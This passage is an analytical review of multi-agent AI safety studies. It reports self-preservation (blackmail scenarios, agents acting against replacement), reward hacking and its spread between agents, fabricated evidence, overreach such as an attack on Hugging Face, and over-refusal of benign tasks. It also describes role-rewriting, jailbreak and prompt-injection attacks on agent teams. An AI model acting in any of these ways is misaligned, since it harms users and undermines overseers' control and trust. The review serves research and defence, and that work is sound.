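They measured success in three ways. An attack achieves "non-rejection" if the response contains no explicit refusal, "partial harmfulness" if it contains some harmful behaviour, and "full harmfulness" if it sets out the harmful behaviour in full detail. The first measure is very lenient, because even a vague or useless answer counts.

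The table gives the results for ChatDev on the 72 questions. The indented rows show attacks on a single stage of work or a single role.

| Target of the attack | No refusal | Partial harm | Full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System level | 97.2% | 54.2% | 43.1% |
| – Designing | 90.3% | 48.6% | 34.7% |
| – Coding | 73.6% | 37.5% | 23.6% |
| – Testing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| – Documenting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
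| Agent level | 93.1% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| – Chief product officer | 80.6% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| – Chief executive officer | 75.0% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| – Chief technology officer | 68.1% | 26.4% | 18.1% |
| – Programmer | 6.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| – Reviewer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tian and colleagues conclude from their experiments that system-level attacks work better than agent-level ones, that harm increases with the number of agents, and that an agent's influence grows with its rank. All three conclusions are less certain than the table makes them look.

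### Is the system-level attack really stronger?

The system-level attack produced full harm on 31 of the 72 questions and the agent-level attack on 20. If the two sets of results were independent, the usual test for a difference between two proportions would give

$$z = \frac{0.431 - 0.278}{\sqrt{0.354 \times 0.646 \times \left(\frac{1}{72} + \frac{1}{72}\right)}} \approx 1.92$$

where 0.354 is the share of successes in both sets combined. Two equally strong attacks would differ by this much or more about 5.5% of the time, or about 8% with a correction for small samples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 31 percentage points. The system-level attack may well be much stronger, but these numbers would also fit two attacks of the same strength.

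A paired test would suit the data better because the two attacks used the same questions. The test uses only the questions on which the attacks had different results, but Tian and colleagues did not publish results for each question. If the system-level attack succeeded on all 20 questions that the agent-level attack did, plus 11 more, a result that lopsided would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time. If the attacks succeeded on entirely different questions, the figure would be about 16%.

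The gap is slightly clearer for partial harm, at 39 questions against 26, and would arise by chance about 3% to 4% of the time. But the order reverses on AdvBench against GPT-3.5 alone, where the system-level attack started ahead, with 46.0% against 39.6%, and finished behind, with 88.7% against 97.5%.

Tian and colleagues also attacked ChatDev with a template, a hand-written system prompt that kept the company's structure and added a well-known jailbreak. The template produced full harm on 29 questions, compared with 31 for the system-level attack and 20 for the agent-level one. On success rate alone, the loop gained almost nothing over a crude prompt, a comparison that Tian and colleagues do not discuss. The loop's advantage should be stealth, since a team with well-fitted roles could carry on with its ordinary work, but the experiments did not measure how well the altered teams did that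 work.

### Do larger teams do more harm?

Tian and colleagues studied the effect of the number of agents by using the template attack on all three frameworks and on the models alone. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 except where the table shows GPT-4.

| Target | Agents | No refusal | Partial harm | Full harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.9% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61.1% | 30.6% | 20.8% |
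| CAMEL | 2 | 94.4% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| MetaGPT | 5 | 98.6% | 47.2% | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | 7 | 98.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| ChatDev with GPT-4 | 7 | 87.5% | 43.1% | 38.9% |

With GPT-3.5, full harm rises at every step from one agent to seven. Partial harm falls from 41.7% for one agent to 34.7% for two, then rises again. That dip may not mean much, because Tian and colleagues do not state whether a fully harmful answer also counts as partially harmful. If it doesn't, the two rates can be added, and the total rises from 57% to 64%, 79% and 92%.

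The bigger problem is that each team size comes with a different framework. ChatDev has more agents than CAMEL, but it also has different prompts, a fixed sequence of stages and the job of turning any user request into software. A working program with a manual is more likely to count as a fully detailed answer. Tian and colleagues note that programs and documents got past GPT-4's content filter, which accounted for most of the responses that GPT-4 discarded. Attacks on teams also had 10 steps to succeed, while attacks on a single agent had 5.

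Putting a model into ChatDev made full harm more common. It rose from 11 questions to 29 with GPT-3.5 and from 15 to 28 with GPT-4, and neither increase is likely to be due to chance. But the design can't show whether having seven agents caused the increase. Testing that would require running the same job in one framework with three, five and seven agents.

### Rank or place in the queue?

An attack's success seems to depend on the rank of the corrupted agent. Corrupting any of the three executives got the team to answer most questions rather than refuse them, while corrupting the programmer or the reviewer got it to answer almost none. Tian and colleagues conclude that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its rank, and compare this with human organisations.

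Yet ChatDev works in sequence, from design to coding, testing and documentation, and its executives act at the start. If the early agents refuse a request, the run ends before a corrupted reviewer gets a turn. Tian and colleagues give this explanation for the results by stage, which it fits as well as rank does. Rank also doesn't predict the order of the executives' scores, since the product officer scored slightly higher than the chief executive. To separate the effects of rank and position, a tester could move the chief executive to the end of the sequence or have a junior agent open the discussion.

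The study does not report how ChatDev handled the 72 questions with all its roles intact, but the low scores give a rough baseline. ChatDev refused every question when only the reviewer was corrupted, so it did not simply answer whatever it was asked. With only the product officer corrupted, it did not refuse 58 of them, even though the other agents still had their original roles. Tian and colleagues call this a domino effect and illustrate it with a conversation from the design stage.

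All the questions in these experiments were openly harmful, so an honest agent earlier in the sequence could recognize them. The 0% result therefore does not prove that the reviewer's role needs no protection. The experiments did not test whether a corrupted checker could cause harm when the request is innocent. For example, the pharmacy's checking agent could approve a wrong dose in an order that no earlier agent had reason to refuse.

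### Changing a role from outside

Evil Geniuses assumes an attacker who can read the agents' roles, rewrite their system prompts and run the team repeatedly. Most outsiders don't have that much access. Two studies from 2026 suggest that attackers need less access when agents can edit their own instructions.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks in February while twenty researchers tried to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. They ran on OpenClaw, a framework that stores an agent's persona and operating instructions in files. The model reads these files on every turn, and the agent can change them.

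One researcher in effect rewrote an agent's role without changing its system prompt. He did not own the agent, called Ash, but he persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash removed people from the server and, on one holiday, sent another agent manipulative emails meant to make it shut down. Ash refused about half of the reminders to follow the document, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal and succeeded every time.

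Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of an internal platform where more than 100 always-on agents, running on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, acted for human users. The attacker set up three accounts with official-sounding names and had each one contact a victim about the same invented audit, naming the other two as references. One victim responded by running a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

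An attacker can also assign an agent a new role in an ordinary message. In another of the Microsoft tests, the attacker told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should report on that agent's setup. The first agent expanded this into a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The false role suited agents whose job was to help others, and nothing in the questionnaire revealed the attacker's involvement.

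### Spread in live systems

The domino effect in ChatDev happened in a scripted sequence. Failures have since spread, or seemed to spread, from one agent to another in several cases in live systems. These cases show that spread can happen, but without a comparison group they can't show how often it does or what causes it.

When other agents asked Ash about the constitution, it gave them the link and explained the document, although nobody had told it to. This gave the researcher a possible route to a second agent. Shapira and colleagues report no harmful act by the agent that received the link, so the case shows that Ash passed the attack on, but not whether it worked again.

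Agents also refused some attacks, and one warned another. Another researcher asked an agent to post a disguised message telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the message and refused, and it also refused more than 14 variants of another trick that used fake authority tags. In a separate case, an agent called Mira carried out a request to move a file, but another agent, Doug, refused it. After the two exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira promised to refuse in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have outlasted the conversation. They stress that they aimed to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates. Their agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenClaw recommends.

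Microsoft Research demonstrated a complete chain by sending one agent a message framed as a game. The message asked the agent to retrieve its user's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data and chose the next target. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' users had to pay for. The original account is clear that the group had six agents, although a later Microsoft Research post says the message passed through more than 100, which is the size of the whole platform.

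False claims spread on the same platform. The attacker induced one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour and got a few more to support the accusation. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up evidence. Later, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and others repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. The manifesto may have helped them refuse, but they had also seen more attacks by then, and Microsoft did not have a similar group without the manifesto for comparison.

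The most serious case involved no outside attacker. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got onto the internet in July 2026 and turned an online service into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board and found that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online host for AI models and datasets. The board may have brought together misbehaving agents more than it spread misbehavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

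The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case with a clearer path. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that browsed the library for good technique found the fraudulent proofs, and the group "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

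### Controlled tests of team structure

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, allows some comparisons that *Evil Geniuses* could not make. It uses one team of four agents for each of five fields: education, finance, health care, law and content generation. It keeps the team and its tasks constant while changing how the agents take turns. In Magentic-One, a lead agent called the orchestrator plans the work and delegates each step. In round-robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in the swarm, each agent chooses which one goes next.

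Each of five attacks had 50 cases. In impersonation, the request falsely claims to come from someone with authority. Colluding agents have system prompts altered to make them work together towards the attacker's goal, while contradicting agents have theirs altered to make them disrupt the work by disagreeing. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged across five models from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 families.

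| Attack | Orchestrator | Round robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 80% | 69% | 53% |
| Impersonation | 74% | 70% | 76% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 16% | 38% | 42% |
| Colluding agents | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| Contradicting agents | 53% | 66% | 57% |

How agents take turns can more than double an attack's success, even when the agents and tasks stay the same. This makes it harder to attribute the differences between CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev to team size. The orchestrator can make a team more or less vulnerable, depending on the attack. It tends to write a user's injected instruction into the plan, which the other agents then carry out. It often leaves out an instruction that turns up later in a tool result, so that instruction has no effect.

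Collusion failed more often than any other attack, but rarely because an agent refused. It needs at least two agents to call harmful tools one after the other, and the next agent often failed to complete its step after one had started. In Kavathekar and colleagues' results, the swarm was at least as vulnerable to collusion as round robin with every model, although they name round robin as the most vulnerable arrangement.

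These tests provide little evidence about contagion, because the attacker had already corrupted each of the colluding agents. The attacker could also add harmful tools to the agents' toolkits, which is more access than even *Evil Geniuses* assumed. Some of the apparent safety came from models being unable to complete tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, had some of the lowest attack success rates, but it completed only 2% to 6% of harmless tasks. A later version, *TAMAS* (2025), has 300 attack cases and adds a sixth attack type and a second framework, CrewAI.

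### Controlled tests of contagion

The best evidence on whether healthy agents catch bad behaviour comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, and fixed each experiment's design and main comparisons in advance. No agent received a hostile instruction or an altered role. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

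Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Writing code that returned the faulty test's wrong answer, for example, counted as cheating. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

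Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did. Team size also made almost no difference when the record was empty. None of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Comparing only lone agents with teams, as Evil Geniuses did, would have made teamwork look like the cause.

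Seeing one accepted cheat in the record had a much larger effect. It raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. To test how much the accepted status mattered, Vaid showed agents the same code and changed only its status. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Even so, most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled rejected. The label seems to work as permission, while the code supplies a method that honest attempts at the problem lack. This matters for teams that rely on a reviewer, because agents can still copy rejected work if they can read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the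 record would stop the spread.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because after the first round Vaid no longer controlled who had a cheating neighbour, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its neighbours to cheat too. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had, perhaps because they saw honest neighbours fail the faulty test. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail it was enough to make 14% of agents cheat.

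Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Warnings worked if they came early. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, so a tester who adds an honest agent to a team should vary when it speaks up.

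Contagion also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a same-year study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All the tasks were programming problems that agents could pass only by cheating, which gave them an unusually strong incentive to cheat. Apart from the AI reviewer, the agents all did the same job. Tian and colleagues proposed that bad behaviour spreads further from a senior agent than from a junior one, but this is still untested.

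## Does an agent's role change how safe it is?

The attacks on teams made agents unsafe by rewriting their roles, but an agent's original role might also affect its safety. If a pharmacy assistant were riskier than a legal assistant built on the same model, testers should spend more time on the pharmacy assistant. Researchers have not found a single answer, partly because they use the word "role" for different things.

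A role can be just a label, or persona; the work of an occupation, such as checking doses and preparing orders; or the pressures of a position, such as a monthly target or the threat of replacement. Each can change without the others. For example, the pharmacy could give its assistant the persona of a ship's captain without changing its refill duties, or set it a quota without changing its persona.

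### Labels

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and demons, on three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Such a model normally answers as the helpful AI assistant that its developers trained it to be. The researchers averaged each model's activations (the long lists of numbers inside it) over its ordinary answers, and again over its answers in character. They call the difference between the two averages the Assistant Axis:

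$$v = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \mu_{\text{characters}}$$

A response's position along $v$ shows how close the model is to its usual persona. The evaluator, reviewer and consultant roles are near the assistant end, while the bard, ghost and hermit roles are far from it.

To test whether models become less safe as they move away from that end, the researchers built two-turn conversations. The first turn combined one of the 275 characters with one of ten unrelated questions. In the second turn, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. Pairing every opening with every harmful question gave 1.21 million combinations.

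The second answer was harmful more often when the first answer was further from the assistant end of the axis. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness between openings. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. The kind of character also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

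Lu and colleagues also tested for cause by moving the models along the axis. They used persona jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to go along with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end greatly reduced the harm. A gentler method, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far:

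$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is its position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is below $\tau$, the formula moves the activation up to $\tau$; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose these settings based on their results on the same tests, so the gain on new material may be smaller.

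Most jobs companies give agents are near the safe end. When Lu and colleagues assigned models roles such as researcher, debugger or lawyer, the models typically still described themselves as AI. Conversations about coding and writing also kept them close to their usual persona, while conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away from it. So the label "pharmacy assistant" probably does little harm by itself, though the model might drift if a distressed patient began to confide in it. However, these were chat models without tools, and safe answers in chat often don't carry over to tool calls.

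Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, measured how well agents performed tasks rather than how safely they behaved. They gave three models 23 personas based on gender, origin, religion or profession, all unrelated to the tasks. The tasks were simulated household chores, online shopping, a card game, operating system commands and database queries. The largest drop, 26.2 points, came in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 with no persona and 45.0 with the persona of a person from Africa. Some personas raised scores, and results on the operating system and database tasks were fairly stable.

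Some of the drop may come from how the personas were assigned rather than from the identities themselves. Cao and colleagues assigned each persona in a short exchange before the task, and the baseline had no such exchange. In the card game, all six personas based on race or origin lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, "White" as well as "Black". We would expect this if the exchange itself distracted the models. A control exchange that assigned no identity would help test this. Lower performance also doesn't mean lower safety, since an incapable agent can look safe.

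There is some evidence that personas affect how well an agent stays within its limits. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares results on the same tasks with and without a persona, keeping the constraints and scoring fixed. Personas improved expert reasoning and organization but also increased the risk of invented facts and broken constraints. One such constraint in the pharmacy is the rule that only a pharmacist releases orders.

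The personas in *The Shadow Self* (2026) describe temperaments. Agents with cautious or public-spirited personas scored 17.6% on one measure of risky behaviour, compared with 21.8% for agents with personas such as "self-first" or "flexible". The widest gap, 8.75 percentage points, was between a risk-averse and a risk-tolerant persona. But telling an agent that it is risk-averse comes close to instructing it to avoid risks, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of a job title.

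### Labels meant to protect

If playing a demon makes a model less safe, playing a kinder character might make it safer. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with the roles of mother and school principal in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*. In their best-known result, DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, fell from 81.4% to 3.6%.

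The role prompt alone did not achieve this. In the full method, the model drafts an answer in its assigned role, and two critics that also play the roles review it. If either critic objects, the model revises the answer, for up to two rounds. The researchers compared this with a list of written safety principles, used both as a prompt alone and with critics. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak for four of the five models.

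| Model | No prompt | Principles only | Roles only | Principles with critics | Roles with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4% | 50.2% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 34.8% | 35.4% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 13.6% | 3.0% |

Without critics, the roles did worse than the principles in three of these models. They did better in Qwen3-235B and in the fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rates were 20% for roles and 27% for principles. The roles had a clear advantage only when critics used them. That result still needs to be checked with harmless requests, because a critic that rejected nearly everything would also score well on a test made of jailbreaks.

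In a smaller experiment without critics, which is the most relevant to agents, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two scenarios, designed by Anthropic, in which an agent can blackmail someone to protect itself. The principal role reduced blackmail from 65% to 11% when the agent knew about an affair. The two roles together reduced it from 36% to 8% when the agent knew about bribery. The fall from 65% to 8% given in the paper's introduction combines the starting rate of the first scenario with the final rate of the second. These are large effects for a few words in a system prompt, but they come from one model and two scenarios, and a different choice of roles worked best in each.

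*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites earlier, less encouraging work in which negative personas greatly increased toxic output while positive ones gave only limited protection. It proposes training a safe role into the model instead of relying on a prompt.

Labels can also describe the user. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, ran the 176 tasks in a public version of AgentHarm under three conditions. In the first, the agent received no information about the user. In the second, the request opened with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films. The third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the biography.

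Both biographies tended to make agents more cautious. DeepSeek 3.2's harm score fell from 38.9% to 32.1% with the plain biography and to 29.2% with the disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 13.7% to 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. These effects were modest, and not all remained statistically reliable after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

The extra caution also affected harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of benign tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the plain one and 46.0% with the mental health disclosure. A pharmacy assistant that behaved this way would give worse service to patients who mentioned their mental health. The caution also gave little protection against a jailbreak. DeepSeek's harm score under a jailbreak stayed above 83% in all three conditions, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 22.8% to about 28% when the agent had a biography.

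Yildirim does not claim that stigma caused the change. The disclosure might have triggered a safety filter, for example, or signalled that the user was vulnerable. In a follow-up with three models, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

### Work that contains the harm

The task an agent is given seems to affect its safety more than its role prompt does. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) studies agents that divide a research question among roles such as planner and web explorer. When the researchers added a role's prompt to a harmful question, the model's internal state moved slightly away from refusal. When they gave each role the tasks that the system had derived from the question, the state moved much further, and attacks succeeded 51% to 76% of the time. However, a task such as gathering background information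 can look more innocent than the question behind it, so the comparison changes how visible the harm is as well as what the agent is doing.

In *SafePro*, Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026) built harmful intent into ordinary professional tasks. Their benchmark has 275 tasks from nine sectors of the US economy. They adapted 195 of these from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments, by keeping most of each assignment and adding a harmful instruction. They wrote the other 80 from scratch, sometimes with a language model's help. A second team member reviewed every task.

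The harm had to be closely related to the job and have a plausible motive. The guidelines give a request to abandon a compliance task and explain how to steal as an example of what to avoid. The acceptable version asks the agent to prepare the compliance instructions but tell staff they can skip some required checks to save work.

One task asks for a guide teaching pharmacy technicians to calculate how long a supply of an expensive drug will last. An added instruction tells staff to prioritize high-cost medications when there are several options. GPT-5-mini included this advice and justified it as a way to reduce audit losses, a reason the request never mentioned. In another task, GPT-5 left a child's aggressive behaviour out of a social worker's report because the user wanted earlier work to look effective. The instructions are about eight times as long as those in AgentHarm, and most of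 what they ask for is legitimate.

Every agent ran in OpenHands with the same tools for running code, searching the web and handling files. A language model judged each run against criteria written for that task. Two other judges ranked the three agents they checked in the same order. The table shows the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome.

| Model | All tasks | Lowest sector | Highest sector |
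|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | Professional services, 57.1% | Health care, 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | Professional services, 48.6% | Finance, 90.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.2% | Professional services, 54.3% | Information, 79.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58.2% | Finance, 45.5% | Wholesale, 77.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | Finance, 31.8% | Government, 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | Professional services, 25.7% | Government, 72.7% |
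| GPT-5.2 | 32.8% | Health care, 20.0% | Government, 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.3% | Information, 8.3% | Manufacturing, 38.7% |

The differences between models are informative because every model received the same tasks. But runs where the agent produced nothing counted as safe, so a model could improve its score by failing to finish.

The differences between sectors are much harder to interpret because each sector has only 22 to 43 tasks. For one model with an unsafe rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 15 to 21 percentage points. Averaged over the eight models, unsafe rates range from 43% in professional services to 63% in government, with most sectors close together.

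Some of the gaps between sectors are too wide to be due to chance. GPT-5 was unsafe on 24 of 33 government tasks but only 6 of 22 finance tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe on 20 of the same 22 finance tasks, its worst result in any sector. The two models differ so much on finance work that it can't be inherently safe or dangerous for agents.

The sectors also involve different kinds of harm, some of which may be easier to spot than others. Government and wholesale had the highest average unsafe rates, and a separate safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard, detected the fewest harmful instructions in those two sectors. Perhaps the instructions there were subtler. Using equally subtle requests in every sector would give a better comparison, but there is no obvious way to measure subtlety.

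### Recognizing harm and doing it anyway

An agent might carry out a harmful task because it doesn't notice the harm, or because it notices and proceeds anyway. To find out which, Zhou, Jangam and colleagues asked three of the models only to judge whether the same instructions contained clear unsafe intent. They also included the original, harmless versions of the instructions, and adjusted the question so that each model wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of them.

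| Model | Flagged as unsafe when asked | Safe outcome as an agent | Smallest possible overlap between flagged and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even if every safe outcome came from a task that Gemini had flagged, Gemini still carried out flagged tasks that made up 40.4% of the total, and the true figure may be higher. Both explanations are therefore partly right. The models missed some of the harm, but they also carried out many tasks that they could identify as harmful when asked.

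However, an agent that can recognize bad intentions when asked may not look for them unprompted when a long assignment gives it plenty of other work. The agents may have known enough to refuse but never applied that knowledge, much as a busy employee might type up a misleading report without thinking about it.

In SafePro, telling agents to decline anything unsafe, unethical or illegal helped only a little. Unsafe rates fell by 5% to 10% in three models tested on 100 of the tasks. A similar instruction had a much larger effect on GPT-4o in AgentHarm, where the whole task was malicious. In SafePro the agent has to find one bad instruction among many good ones, and the reminder may also conflict with the instruction to complete the job.

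Checking the request separately worked better. When the models received definitions of the safety categories and only had to classify the instructions, they caught 88% to 92% of the harmful ones. The published scores imply that 97% to 98% of the requests they flagged were harmful. The pharmacy could run such a check before its assistant starts work, but each request would then need an extra model call.

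Smaller models built to detect harmful instructions performed poorly. gpt-oss-safeguard, which followed a policy written for these tasks, detected 50.5% of the harmful instructions. Qwen3Guard, which uses fixed categories, detected 10.9% and missed all 31 in manufacturing. A filter that works well on openly harmful chat requests could therefore let most of these instructions through.

### Pressure and temptation

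Unlike SafePro, in which someone asks the agent to do harm, *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that nobody has asked to do anything wrong. It borrows the fraud triangle from criminology, which explains fraud by a pressure, an opportunity and a way for the offender to justify it.

The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 35 scenarios that combine seven industries with five kinds of threat to the agent: shutdown, a conflict with its original goal, the loss of an upgrade, worse tools, or reduced access to data or computing power. Each scenario also gives the agent a chance to respond improperly. In one, a hospital's referral agent learns that it could be disconnected because staff distrust it. The responsible manager is away, and the agent can edit the calendar entry for the review. In another, an insurance company's agent is checking the expense claims of an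 employee who wants it shut down.

The agent discovers the threat and the opportunity while doing two or three routine tasks. When it finishes, a message closes its task list and gives it one more chance to act. The researchers ran ten models through every scenario 25 times and repeated the tests with the threat, the opportunity or both removed. The table shows how often the agent misbehaved.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both |
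|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
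| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Without a threat or an opportunity, the agents almost never misbehaved. Similarly, in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents with the simple goal of maximizing income never traded with their rival or even sent it a message.

Zhang and colleagues stress that misbehaviour was usually most common when a scenario had both a threat and an opportunity. Judging by their figures, the opportunity seems to have mattered more. Averaged over the ten models, adding an opportunity to a scenario that already had a threat raised misbehaviour by 16 percentage points, while adding a threat to a scenario that already had an opportunity raised it by 7. In the two smallest GPT models, the threat made misbehaviour slightly less common.

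Part of this difference may come from the scoring. In the shutdown scenario for an office agent, for example, the judge considers whether the agent knew that someone could extend its operation. If the researchers remove that information, some of the agent's actions no longer count as attempts to influence that person. Knowing about the opportunity therefore affects both what the agent does and what the judge can call misbehaviour.

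The rate varied widely between models, from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions did better within two families. The rate fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% to 0.2% between the two Claude models. An operator worried about how an agent reacts to being replaced would apparently gain more by changing the model than by changing the agent's industry.

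The industries are hard to compare because each combination of industry and threat has only one scenario, so the effect of working in health care can't be separated from the details of a particular hospital story. Repeating a story 25 times measures the model's response to it more precisely, but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different story from the same industry. In health care, the GPT-5.4 models misbehaved most reliably when they lost access to data. In law, a threat to the agent's goal had the greatest effect on most models. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalizing from five scenarios to an entire industry.

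That health care scenario also shows how hard it can be to identify a motive. The agent has lost most of the patient history it uses to choose a specialist, and its performance measure rewards same-day appointments whether or not the specialist is suitable. An agent that books the most convenient specialist may be trying to protect its access to data, or it may just be following a badly chosen measure, as many human schedulers would.

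Some agents may also suspect that they are in a test. The office agent's system prompt describes its environment as live production, not a test. In one software scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether being replaced was a test. It then wrote its own priorities into storage that its successor would read, so suspicion did not lead to good behaviour in this case.

### Targets at work

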